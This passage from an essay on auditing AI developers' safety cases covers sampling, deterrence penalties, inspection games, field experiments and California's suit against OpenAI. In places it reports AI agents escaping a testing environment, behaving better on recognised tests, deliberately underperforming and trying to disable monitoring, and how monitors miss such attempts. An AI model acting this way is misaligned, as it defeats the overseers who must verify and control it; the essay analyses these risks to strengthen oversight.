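Finally, the formulas assume that the inspector recognises every defect in the sample. Auditors call the danger of missing a defect in this way "nonsampling risk", and increasing the sample size does not remove it. *Audit Sampling* (2017), a guide from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), reflects this limit in its definition of a representative sample, whose results should correspond, at the stated level of risk, to what the auditor would have found by examining all the items in the same way. A clean sample of 55 claims can therefore stand in for an examination of all 400 by the same inspector with the same access, but it cannot rule out defects that this inspector would have overlooked.

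## The case from deterrence: the chance of inspection keeps self-assessments honest

A random sample will usually miss a single false claim in an otherwise careful safety case. That matters less if the developer never certifies the claim for fear that the inspector might find it. Most tax returns go unaudited every year, but the possibility of an audit still affects what people declare.

Economists trace this reasoning to Gary Becker, who in 1968 treated breaking the law as a calculation. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes Becker's rational offender as someone who weighs the gain from misconduct against the probability of detection and the severity of the punishment. The same calculation gives the smallest penalty that would keep a developer honest.

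### When honesty pays

Suppose a developer knows that one of its claims is false and would gain *G* by certifying it anyway. The gain might be an earlier release, or the money saved by not building a safeguard. An inspector examines a share *s* of the claims at random and recognises a defect with probability *q*, so the chance of catching this lie is *s* × *q*. If the inspector catches it, the developer pays a penalty *P*. Lying then yields *G* − *s* × *q* × *P* on average, and honesty pays when that amount is negative:

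*G* < *s* × *q* × *P*

For deterrence to work, the penalty must exceed *G*/(*s* × *q*). An inspector who examines 124 of 400 claims covers 31 per cent of the list, which gives a 95 per cent chance of drawing at least one of eight defective claims. If the inspector recognises every defect, the penalty must be more than 3.2 times the gain. If the inspector recognises only 30 per cent of them (*q* = 0.3), it must be more than 10.8 times the gain. That drop in *q* weakens deterrence as much as cutting the sample from 124 claims to 37 would.

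Under the stratified plan for the invented safety case, the required penalty differs by grade:

| Stratum | Share inspected | Penalty needed if *q* = 1 | Penalty needed if *q* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 100% | 1.0 × gain | 3.3 × gain |
| Major | 37% | 2.7 × gain | 9.1 × gain |
| Routine | 9% | 11.4 × gain | 38 × gain |

This pattern makes sense if developers gain the most from lying about critical claims. It also gives them another reason to want an awkward claim graded as routine.

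The condition assumes that the developer keeps its gain even if it is caught. If the law also takes the gain away, the penalty can be smaller by that amount, so the multiples of 3.2 and 10.8 fall to 2.2 and 9.8.

It also assumes a separate penalty for each false claim. A regulator could instead impose one large penalty on the whole declaration if the inspector finds any lie in it. A developer that lied about eight of the 400 claims would then face a 95 per cent chance of paying if *q* is 1, and about 54 per cent if *q* is 0.3. The penalty would have to exceed only 1.05 or 1.8 times the combined gain from all eight lies. This change makes no difference to a developer with a single lie, so deterrence, like sampling, is weakest against one well-chosen false claim.

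### The penalties in current law

Under California's SB 53, the state's Attorney General can sue for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If an inspector examined 31 per cent of claims, that maximum would deter only lies worth less than $310,000 if *q* were 1, or $93,000 if *q* were 0.3. Most of the law's duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which is more than $1 million a day.

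SB 53 also doesn't provide for inspections, so the chance of detection depends on whistleblowers, journalists and outside groups. According to Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim* (2026), a watchdog claimed in February 2026 that OpenAI had violated the law with its model GPT-5.3-Codex, and OpenAI denied it.

The EU AI Act allows much larger fines. Under Article 101, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The grounds include supplying misleading information and refusing access for an evaluation. With 31 per cent of claims inspected, a fine of 3 per cent of turnover would deter lies worth up to 3.4 days' revenue if *q* is 1. If *q* is 0.3, it would deter lies worth up to about one day's revenue, or $56 million for a developer with an annual turnover of $20 billion.

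A false safety claim could be worth more than that if it brought a major release forward by a few weeks or reassured investors. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cites a report that California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI.

Besides fining a developer, the Commission can restrict a model's availability or have it withdrawn from the European market. Losing one month's worldwide revenue to a suspension would cost a developer nearly three times as much as the maximum fine. Customers, investors and staff may also leave a company that an inspector has caught lying. The fines alone look too small, so the deterrence argument depends on these other losses, but no one has measured how large they would be for a frontier developer.

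In Winston Harrington's 1988 model of regulation, a company that fails an inspection moves into a group that the regulator inspects much more often, and it must show compliance to leave. This prospect can keep companies compliant even when the fine for a single violation is less than the cost of obeying the rule. For a frontier developer, close inspection of every claim in its next few safety cases could mean long delays, which it might fear more than a $1 million fine.

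### Why the inspector needs incentives too

So far the share of claims inspected has been fixed, but somebody has to choose it and pay for the inspections. Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir's *Inspection Games* (2002) surveys mathematical models in which an inspector with limited resources faces a party that may break the rules. In the simplest version, a developer decides whether to certify one claim honestly or falsely, and at the same time the inspector decides whether to examine it. The inspector spends *c* on an examination and gains *B* from catching a false claim.

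Neither side can settle on a fixed choice if penalties and rewards are large enough to matter. If the inspector always examines the claim, the developer will be honest, and the inspector is wasting money. If the inspector therefore stops, the developer can lie safely, which makes inspection worthwhile again. The only equilibrium is a mixed one, in which both sides choose at random, with probabilities that leave the other side nothing to gain by changing. The developer is indifferent when the expected penalty equals the gain, and the inspector is indifferent when the expected value of a catch equals the cost of looking. This gives

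probability of inspection = *G* / (*q* × *P*)

probability of a false claim = *c* / (*q* × *B*)

Suppose the lie is worth $1 million to the developer, the penalty is $20 million and *q*, the chance that an examination catches a lie, is 0.3. The inspector then examines the claim 17 per cent of the time. If an examination costs $20,000 and catching a lie is worth $1 million to the inspector, the developer lies about one time in fifteen.

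The second formula does not include the penalty. If legislators double the penalty to $40 million, the inspector examines the claim half as often, with a probability of about 8 per cent, and the developer lies exactly as often as before. George Tsebelis argued more generally, in a 1989 article on crime and punishment, that heavier penalties change the behaviour of the police rather than that of offenders. In this model, the developer lies less often if inspection costs less, *q* is higher or the inspector gets a greater reward for catching a lie.

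Agarwal and colleagues found the same trade-off when they applied the game to training AI models. One model, the solver, answers questions and gains from giving persuasive wrong answers. A second model, the auditor, decides whether to challenge each answer. Stronger penalties discourage the solver from bluffing, but they also leave the auditor with less to find and so less reason to look. They also showed that the two models generally would not settle into the mixed equilibrium as they learn, so they keep adjusting both models' rewards during training. In tests with Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, this reduced hallucinations in programming tasks by up to 52 per cent. The experiment concerned models rather than companies, but it supports the view that people designing an oversight scheme have to set the auditor's incentives as carefully as the penalties.

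A regulator has a simpler remedy, which Avenhaus and colleagues call inspector leadership, if it can bind itself in advance. It announces an inspection rate just above the mixed-equilibrium rate and must keep to it. In the example, an announced rate of 20 per cent makes the expected penalty $1.2 million, which is more than the developer would gain by lying, so the developer's best choice is always to be honest.

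The two-tier design can work this way because a stated rule fixes the sample. The rule is hard to keep after several years of clean results, when inspections look like a waste of money and a budget committee wants to cut them. The inspector also has to estimate the gain, *G*, which the developer knows much better. If the true gain is $2 million, a 20 per cent inspection rate will not deter false reporting.

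### Which claims to check, and how to treat a confession

Random inspection spends some effort checking statements that nobody would make falsely. Robert Townsend's 1979 model of costly state verification shows how to avoid this. In the model, a lender cannot see how much a borrower has earned but can pay to find out. The cheapest contract resembles an ordinary loan, in which the borrower owes a fixed sum and the lender investigates only if the borrower says they cannot pay it.

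A safety inspector can likewise ask what the developer would gain if a claim were false. The claim that a model falls below a dangerous-capability threshold, and so needs no extra safeguards, deserves a high inspection rate. An admission that a safeguard failed half its tests needs much less scrutiny, because a developer has little reason to invent it. Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png extended this type of model in 1989 and found that the best audits are random and that people found truthful in an audit should be rewarded. A developer might, for example, get a faster review of its next release. But in these models, an investigation always reveals the truth, meaning that *q* is 1.

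Leniency for self-reported faults can bring to light some defects that inspections would miss. In Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell's 1994 model, an offender who confesses pays slightly less than the average penalty an offender who stays silent can expect. Offenders therefore prefer to confess, which saves the authorities the effort of finding them. Deterrence hardly weakens, because the expected penalty for breaking the law is nearly the same as before. With 31 per cent of claims inspected and a *q* of 0.3, the expected penalty for silence is 9.3 per cent of the full penalty, so the penalty for confessing would have to be lower than that.

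This matters for safety cases because a developer may sign a claim in good faith and discover months later that it is false, after which staying silent amounts to concealment. Kaplow and Shavell's offender already has the gain when deciding whether to confess, but a developer that admits its claim was false may have to pause a training run or withdraw a model. It will confess only if the reduced penalty plus the lost gain is less than the expected penalty for silence. If the full penalty is 10.8 times the gain, just enough to deter the original lie, even a complete amnesty gives the developer almost no reason to confess. If it is 20 times the gain, the developer will confess as long as the reduced penalty is below 4.3 per cent of the full one. Leniency therefore works only if the full penalty is well above the minimum needed to deter the original lie.

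### Evidence from pollution, tax and workplace safety

Four field experiments have tested whether checks change behaviour, each covering a slightly different part of the argument. The closest to the two-tier design took place in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to commission yearly pollution audits from private firms that they chose and paid. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

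Researchers worked with the state regulator and 473 plants over two years. About half the plants kept the existing system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Engineers then repeated a random selection of the auditors' measurements, and in the second year the auditors' pay also depended on accuracy. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, while the repeat measurements showed that 59 per cent did. The new system made auditors 80 per cent less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. In response, the plants reduced their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations.

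The experiment is strong evidence that random re-checks, as part of a package of changes, can improve a first tier of reports. It cannot show how much the re-checks would have achieved alone, because the researchers changed the auditors' selection and pay at the same time. The auditors whose honesty improved were also outsiders, who had little to lose from telling the truth once the plants no longer paid them. A developer that assesses itself always has a stake in the result.

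*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) reports a less encouraging result from a second experiment by the same team in Gujarat. The researchers doubled the inspection rate for a randomly chosen group of plants, assigning the extra visits at random, but compliance rose only slightly. The regulator tended to reserve harsh penalties for extreme violators, and the random visits found fewer of them than the visits that officials targeted. The researchers estimated that inspections chosen by officials reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections would have. As the condition for honesty implies, more inspection does little if violators expect no penalty. The result also supports letting experienced inspectors choose some inspections based on their suspicions.

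In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (2011), Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues randomly divided more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers into a group whose returns the tax authority audited thoroughly and a group it did not audit. The next year, the authority sent letters to randomly chosen taxpayers, telling some that they would certainly be audited and others that they had a 50 per cent chance of an audit. Both the earlier audits and the letters led people to declare more of the income that only they reported, and the threat of a certain audit had the larger effect of the two threats.

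Neither had any effect on income that an employer or bank had already reported to the authority, because people evaded tax on only about 0.3 per cent of it, compared with roughly 40 per cent of the income they reported themselves. Independent records thus did more than the threat of audits to keep people honest. A safety inspector could look for similar records outside the developer's control, such as a cloud provider's logs of computing use, but no outside party has a comparable record of what a model would do in an unfamiliar situation.

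The fourth experiment measured safety itself. California's workplace regulator chose some sites in hazardous industries for inspection at random. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Injury rates fell by 9.4 per cent relative to the comparison group, though the margin of error extended almost to zero, and the cost of injuries fell by 26 per cent. Because these workplaces had been inspected, the improvement may have come from repairing the hazards that inspectors pointed out rather than from fear of a future inspection. The distinction matters for AI because a frontier developer probably has many faults it does not know about.

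### Mistakes, and inspections the developer can see coming

A penalty cannot deter a developer from certifying a false claim that it believes. It can make the developer check more carefully before signing, but only if it also applies to mistakes. If it applies only to deliberate lies, a developer is safer not running a test that might go badly. SB 53 partly avoids this problem, because it exempts false statements only if they were both reasonable and made in good faith. Punishing every error would give the developer more reason to look for faults but also more reason to hide the ones it finds, which is another argument for combining penalties with leniency.

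Inspection deters deliberate lies only if the developer doesn't know which claims the inspector will check. If the inspector examines 31 per cent of claims and the developer knows in advance which ones, the developer can lie about the rest without risk, however large the penalty.

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, simulated this problem over twelve reporting rounds. In their central example, a company overstated a performance figure by five percentage points whenever it expected no audit. It escaped detection in every run when it knew the audit dates in advance, even if the auditor had picked them at random before announcing them. A policy of inspecting every later round after finding a suspicious gap also failed, because the company reported honestly on the scheduled dates and no gap ever appeared. Harrington's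 scheme would have the same problem, since it depends on the first inspection finding something.

When the auditor kept the dates secret, the result reversed. Burnat and Davidson tested a company that exaggerated in every round and another that guessed the audit dates. The auditor caught both in all 30 runs, on average one or two rounds after the start.

The benchmark also includes a simulated company that reduces the amount of evidence behind its figures. The auditor allows for statistical noise, so its tolerance rises from about three percentage points for a report based on 1,000 cases to about ten for one based on 100, and an exaggeration of five points passes. Requiring at least 500 cases exposed this at the first audit, though it would also flag companies with an innocent reason for a small sample. All the data are artificial, and the simulated companies follow fixed rules without weighing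 gains against penalties, so the benchmark can show which tricks would work against which audits but not whether a real developer would use them.

deVadoss did include gains and penalties in a simulation of 500 invented deployments, each covering eight kinds of situation. The developer tells the auditor how often customers use its system in each kind of situation, and the auditor selects test cases accordingly. A developer can thus pass more easily by exaggerating the share of situations in which its system works well. The regulator later compares the declaration with actual use and charges a penalty that grows with the discrepancy.

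Without a penalty, declaring the truth was the developer's best choice in only 2.4 per cent of the deployments. Systems that failed too often to deserve approval had a 46 per cent chance of getting it, compared with 0.2 per cent when developers declared the truth. Once the penalty weight reached ten times the value of approval, that chance fell back to about 0.2 per cent. deVadoss proves that, in general, no finite penalty of this type makes developers completely honest, because the penalty for a very small exaggeration is smaller than the benefit. A sufficiently large penalty can still limit how much harm a false declaration hides, provided the regulator can observe how customers actually use the system.

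In his second simulation, systems behave better on the test cases they recognise, and even partial recognition is a serious problem. A system just over the failure limit almost never passes when the auditor selects cases secretly. It wrongly passes 9 per cent of the time if it recognises half of the test cases, and 33 per cent if it recognises three-quarters. Penalising the developer cannot replace secret selection, because the developer may not know that its model behaves differently in tests.

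### California's suit against OpenAI

A lawsuit that California filed on 16 November 2026 could give the first indication of the penalties a frontier developer faces for misleading safety statements. *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, from the California Attorney General's Office, claims that OpenAI "misled and endangered the public" by developing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. It alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight but, in the weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped the testing environment. That phrase doesn't distinguish between ignoring the signs and missing them, a difference that is crucial for deterrence.

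No court had ruled on these allegations, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Myrow (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* that the company also denied stonewalling the state's investigation.

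The complaint's title page cites California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance statute, but not SB 53. The state seeks $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted one violation for each of the roughly 80 occasions when the state says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents during testing, the two named OpenAI entities would owe about $400,000 in total. California courts have sometimes counted a violation for every person who received a misleading statement, which could produce a far larger total. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices the state calls unlawful, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Giving up those profits would bring the total closer to what the condition for honesty requires.

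The suit also tests the incentive to self-report. In September OpenAI published a framework for disclosing incidents, promising to err on the side of transparency "even when significance is uncertain", according to Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI*. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reported that, two months later, California built its case partly on OpenAI's disclosures. The state says the figure of more than 80 also came from the company and exceeds what OpenAI had told the public. Other developers may conclude that disclosure gives prosecutors evidence, unless the court or a later law gives credit for it. They may also conclude that silence is worse, since the state accuses OpenAI of revealing too little.

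Litigation can also uncover some of what an inspector would. Stanford law professor Daniel Ho told Myrow that a fuller account of what happened could emerge in discovery, when each side must hand over relevant evidence. But a settlement before trial could keep much of that evidence private and leave undecided whether OpenAI's statements were false.

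## The objection that a safety case is an argument, not a set of separate items

Auditors can sample invoices because errors in invoices add up. If a company has 400 invoices for $25,000 each and one of them is 10 per cent too high, the total of $10 million is wrong by only 0.025 per cent. Errors in a safety case can't be totalled in this way. If its conclusion depends on the claim that agents cannot reach the live internet, and that claim is false, the case does not show that the training run is safe, even if its other 399 claims are true.

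Even a low defect rate is a problem when a conclusion needs every one of its premises. Suppose all 40 critical claims in the invented safety case must be true, and each independently has a 99 per cent chance of being true. The chance that all 40 are true is 0.99^40, or about 67 per cent. Most auditors would be pleased with a defect rate of about 1 per cent, but here it leaves about a one-in-three chance that at least one necessary claim is false.

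Safety engineers had a similar worry long before anyone wrote safety cases for AI. Tim Kelly of the University of York listed seven traps for people who write safety cases, and ONR reproduces the list in its guide for inspectors. Kelly thought the biggest trap was aiming to produce a document instead of a compelling argument. He also warned that nobody can judge an argument by counting the boxes in its diagram. An inspector who counts sound claims can make the same mistake.

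The stratified plan answers part of the objection because it inspects every critical claim. A single false critical claim will therefore be inspected, although with a *q* of 0.6 the inspector would still miss the error four times in ten. The plan also relies on correct grading, and a claim's importance depends on which other claims rely on it. The claim that certain transcripts are in write-once storage looks routine, but it is critical if 30 claims about monitoring rely on those transcripts. Inspectors should therefore grade each claim by tracing what depends on it. Even perfect grading does not help when the defect lies outside the individual claims.

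### Dangers missing from the case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, led the independent inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009. In a later speech, *Zen and Safety Cases* (2017), he attributed the loss to fuel leaking onto hot pipes.

The defence company BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence project team drew up a safety case for the Nimrod, with QinetiQ as independent adviser, according to the extract in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*. The work took nearly four years, cost more than £400,000 and ended in March 2005, 18 months before the fire. Haddon-Cave concluded that the safety case "missed the key dangers", as quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*. A careful safety case would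 have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft, according to the summary reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*.

Haddon-Cave traced the failure to a widespread assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The people writing the safety case were looking for support for a conclusion they already held. ONR's guide lists this among the faults he found common to poor safety cases. Others were that minor hazards got as much attention as catastrophic ones, and that auditors tended to look at the process behind a safety case rather than its substance.

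Randomly sampling entries from the Nimrod safety case could not have revealed dangers that the case omitted. But Haddon-Cave also called the case "riddled with errors", and random sampling is good at exposing general carelessness. An inspector who checked a few dozen entries against a real aircraft would probably have found enough mistakes to reject the whole document. The Nimrod case is therefore stronger evidence against reviewing paperwork than against sampling. It also shows that appointing an independent adviser does not guarantee a sound safety case.

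Inspectors have to look outside the developer's list to find hazards it omits. They can write their own list before they read the developer's, and then compare the two. Suppose the developer lists 50 hazards, the inspectors list 30, and 24 appear on both lists. The developer has then found 80 per cent of the inspectors' hazards. If it found the same share of all hazards, there are about 50/0.8 = 62.5 in total. The two lists together contain 56, so six or seven hazards are probably on neither. Biologists use this method to estimate the size of animal populations from two rounds of trapping.

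The estimate is too low if both teams overlook the same things, which is likely when they have similar training and have read the same papers. Inspectors can reduce the overlap by talking to people who did not write the safety case. Haddon-Cave noted that operators at the Nimrod's base did not know the original safety case existed, although air and ground crews knew most about how the aircraft flew. The equivalent staff at an AI developer are the engineers who maintain the sandbox and the people who answer its alerts.

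### True evidence for an unsupported conclusion

In the two-tier design, the inspector already checks whether the evidence for a sampled claim supports it. But a safety case also includes steps where several claims together are meant to establish a broader one, and an inspector who only confirms facts may never examine those steps.

Many published evaluation reports had this weakness in 2025. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, reviewed what OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had published about their models' dangerous capabilities. OpenAI reported four biology tests of its model o3. The model did so well on one that OpenAI said the test was reaching saturation, and it matched or clearly beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI still concluded that o3 was below its threshold for high biological risk, but did not explain why. An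 inspector who repeated all four tests could have confirmed every score without learning whether OpenAI's conclusion followed from them.

Test scores also depend on elicitation, the effort testers make to draw out a model's full ability. In its test of AI research skills, Google DeepMind reported a score of about 0.15 when it gave a model one attempt at each task, and about 0.72 when it later allowed several. Meta concluded from low scores that one of its models had no dangerous hacking skills, but other researchers tested it more thoroughly and raised the score on one set of tasks from 5 to 100 per cent. According to Stein-Perlman, the model did not have dangerous skills, so Meta reached a true conclusion by faulty reasoning. An inspector should still record a defect, because a developer using the same reasoning could clear a dangerous model later.

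Stein-Perlman acknowledged choosing the elicitation examples because they were bad, so they do not show how common the problem was. The companies' arguments have also changed. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a follow-up from August 2025, describes a shift in the case for releasing a model, which now depended on its safeguards and no longer on its inability to do harm. Inspectors can test individual safeguards more easily than they can confirm that a model lacks a dangerous ability, but somebody still has to show that the safeguards together cover every route to harm. For training runs, OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines address the complaint about missing explanations by requiring a written argument and a dissent report.

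Checking requirements one at a time can miss a failure to achieve their overall purpose. In the United States, forensic laboratories use software to interpret mixed DNA samples, and each laboratory must do its own validation before using the software in criminal cases. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) compares five of these validation reports with the relevant standard, ASB 018. All five could count as compliant, but all fell short of what the standard was meant to achieve. For example, its drafters wanted laboratories to find the conditions under which the software fails and restrict its use to avoid them. The laboratories ran tests but avoided describing errors as failures, and set no such restrictions.

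Jin and colleagues blame vague verbs such as "consider" and requirements that treat the parts of a validation separately. A laboratory can meet one requirement to test and another to discuss limits without using the test results to set the limits. Five reports are a small sample, and the researchers judged compliance themselves, but the laboratories were assessing their own work, as a self-certifying AI developer does.

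### Sampling whole lines of argument

An inspector can sample the steps of reasoning as well as the facts by selecting complete lines of argument, each running from the top claim of the safety case down to the raw evidence. ONR already expects a safety case to set out a clear trail from claims through arguments to evidence, so an inspector who cannot follow a line has found a defect.

Suppose the 400 claims form a regular tree. One top claim rests on seven main claims, each main claim on seven intermediate claims, and each intermediate claim on seven basic claims, which makes 1 + 7 + 49 + 343 = 400. The tree has 57 steps at which seven claims support a broader one. Under each main claim, the inspector randomly picks four of the seven intermediate claims, and then one basic claim under each of those. This gives 28 lines of argument from the top claim to a basic claim, which together contain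 64 different claims. The table compares this sample with 64 claims drawn individually from the whole list.

| What may be defective | Chance of inspection, 64 single claims | Chance of inspection, 28 lines |
|---|---|---|
| The step from the main claims to the top claim | 16% | 100% |
| The step to a given main claim | 16% | 100% |
| The step to a given intermediate claim | 16% | 57% |
| A given basic claim | 16% | 8% |

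Sampling by line halves the chance that the inspector checks any given basic claim. But it makes the inspector far more likely to examine a bad inference, and certain to examine one near the top of the tree, where it would do the most damage. It also takes more reading, because to judge a step the inspector has to ask whether its seven supporting claims would be enough if they were all true, and what else would have to be true. The inspector therefore reads 252 of the 400 claims but checks the raw evidence for only 28. Real safety cases are less regular, and one piece of evidence may support several lines, so an inspector would have to work out the probabilities for each case.

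People who assess a safety case's argument need a different skill from those who verify test scores. One of Kelly's traps is an imbalance of skills, in which a company has people who can write a safety case but too few who can challenge it. An inspectorate that hires only testers would have the same problem.

### One assumption beneath many claims

Suppose that 60 of the 400 claims rest on test results, and that all 60 are defective because they wrongly assume the model behaves in use as it does in tests. A random sample of 55 claims will contain about eight of them. Suppose also that an inspector has a 30 per cent chance of recognising the problem in any one of these claims. If the eight judgements were independent, the chance of recognising it at least once would be 1 − 0.7^8, or 94 per cent. But an inspector who shares the developer's assumption will accept it all eight times, so the overall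 chance of detection stays close to 30 per cent, however many claims the inspector examines.

Software engineers ran into the same problem when they had separate teams write versions of the same program, hoping that a fault in one version would not appear in the others. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reviewed the experiments and found that reliability improved much less than it would have if the versions had failed independently. One reason is that some inputs are difficult, so when one version fails on an input, the others are more likely to fail on it too. An AI developer might use three monitors that each miss 1 per cent of harmful actions. Together they would miss one harmful action in a million if they failed independently, but one in a hundred if the same 1 per cent looked innocent to all three.

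Containment is another assumption that many claims depend on, and the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 showed that a claim to have contained AI agents can be false.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies catastrophic risk from AI, have proposed making developers state such assumptions openly. Safety cases in other industries already had to do this, but *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) worked out what it would involve for AI evaluations. Evaluators usually list the ways a model could cause harm, design simpler proxy tasks for each, and try to get the model to perform them. If it cannot, the developer infers that the model is safe. The paper identifies three assumptions behind that inference and considers whether a developer could justify them, both for people misusing a model and for a model causing harm on its own.

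| Assumption | For misuse by people | For a model acting on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators have considered every relevant route to harm | Perhaps, with expert help | Much harder, because the model may notice routes that people do not |
| A model that fails the proxy task would also fail the dangerous one | Perhaps | Unclear how, because the model may succeed in ways no human would |
| Evaluators have drawn out the model's full ability | Perhaps, if they have better access than attackers | Unclear how, because the model may underperform deliberately |

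Forecasts about future models need seven further assumptions. One is that warning signs will appear long enough before the dangerous ability for evaluators to catch them. Barnett and Thiergart say developers cannot robustly justify this assumption, because no method exists to predict how far in advance the signs will appear.

One proposal is for developers to publish their assumptions and the reasons for them, and for outside experts to review both. In the two-tier design, each assumption would become an entry on the list. Inspectors could examine them all, because there would be few of them and much depends on each. A written assumption is also easier to question than an unstated one that shapes the reasoning in 60 places. But the developer can list only the assumptions it knows it is making, so inspectors would have to look for others as they follow the argument.

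Barnett and Thiergart also propose that regulators stop development of high-risk systems unless the assumptions hold with very high probability. They say many of these assumptions cannot yet be justified, so the rule could halt much frontier work. Someone who rejects the rule can still accept their more modest point that a test result supports no conclusion beyond the test itself unless the assumptions behind it are justified.

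### Failures too rare to test for

Some claims put the failure rate so low that nobody can test for long enough to support them. Civil aircraft, for example, are commonly required to have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini note that a system that just meets this requirement would still have about a one-in-ten chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

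In 1993 two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long testers would need for such a requirement. Their example is a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. If failures arrive at a constant rate, the mean time to failure is

10 hours / −ln(1 − 10^−9) ≈ 10 billion hours

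Testers running one copy would therefore wait an average of 1.14 million years to see a failure, and even with 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years. Repairing faults along the way does not shorten the wait enough, because the common faults appear early and the rare ones remain. In data that Littlewood and Strigini cite from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

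Littlewood and Strigini asked what testers may conclude if they see no failures at all. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, they derive

chance of no failure in the next *t* hours = *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

where *t*₀ is the number of failure-free hours so far. After 1,000 such hours, the system has an even chance of surviving another 1,000, a 9 per cent chance of surviving 10,000, and a 0.1 per cent chance of surviving a million. An even chance of surviving a billion hours takes a billion hours of perfect testing. The formula also shows what was wrong with the Nimrod team's confidence. By itself, a record of 30 years without a given kind of accident offers only an even chance that the next 30 years will pass without one.

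A frontier developer might claim that its agent tries to disable its monitoring in fewer than one run in a million. By the rule of three, supporting that claim with 95 per cent confidence takes 3 million runs without an attempt. If each run lasts an hour, one copy of the agent would need 342 years, but 1,000 copies running in parallel could finish in 125 days. For a claim of one in a billion, the same 1,000 copies would need 342 years. Even at a rate of one in a million, an agent that does ten million runs a day would try to disable its monitoring ten times a day on average.

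The 3 million runs also have to resemble real use. Littlewood and Strigini stress that testers learn about reliability only in the environment they reproduce. If an agent can recognise tests, testers may never reproduce the relevant environment. A repair to the model can also introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini see no way to gain confidence that it has not except another long period without failures. A developer that retrains its model every few weeks would never complete the 125 days on one version.

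Engineers in other fields work around such limits with safety margins. A bridge that holds twice its intended load will almost certainly hold the intended load. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this reasoning rarely works for software, because software tends to fail on particular, non-obvious combinations of events rather than under a measurable excess of stress. Passing a harder test therefore does not show that the software will handle easier cases. The same is presumably true of language models, which may refuse a blunt harmful request but comply with an oddly worded one.

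A developer can add other evidence, such as its record with earlier models, but the benefit is limited. If a method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, and the observer had no prior opinion, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance of success next time at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After eight safe models in a row, the chance that the ninth is safe would be 90 per cent, provided that it resembles the earlier ones. Combining a good record with long testing raises confidence further, but they found the gain too small to close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

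Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, revisited the problem almost two decades later and found their basic message still valid. Cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but the main doubt then became whether the testing equipment was sound and judged each result correctly. The same doubt would apply to the 3 million agent runs, since people could not read them all and another model would have to look for attempts to disable the monitoring. If that model recognises only half of such attempts, a result of no detected attempts supports a bound of two in a million. The result supports no bound on any kind of attempt the model cannot recognise.

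Littlewood and Strigini also denied setting a fixed limit, because what testers can show depends on the system. In a favourable case from Butler and Finelli's calculation, a system has to respond only once a month and a test takes a tenth of a second, so 16 days of testing are enough for the one-in-a-billion requirement. Some AI safeguards can also be tested quickly. If a tester can trigger an unanswered priority alert every second, 3,000 successful pauses take 50 minutes and support a failure rate below one in a thousand. An inspector who samples that claim can therefore check it properly, but could only report that nobody has tested the one-in-a-billion claim about the agent enough.

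### Fragile assurance

Longer testing would not settle every claim either. The position paper *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, May 2026) applies the term "fragile assurance" to safety claims when an independent party cannot reproduce the check under comparable conditions, or when the structure of the evidence prevents it from supporting the inference to the claim. A fragile claim may still be true, but people treat it as better supported than it is.

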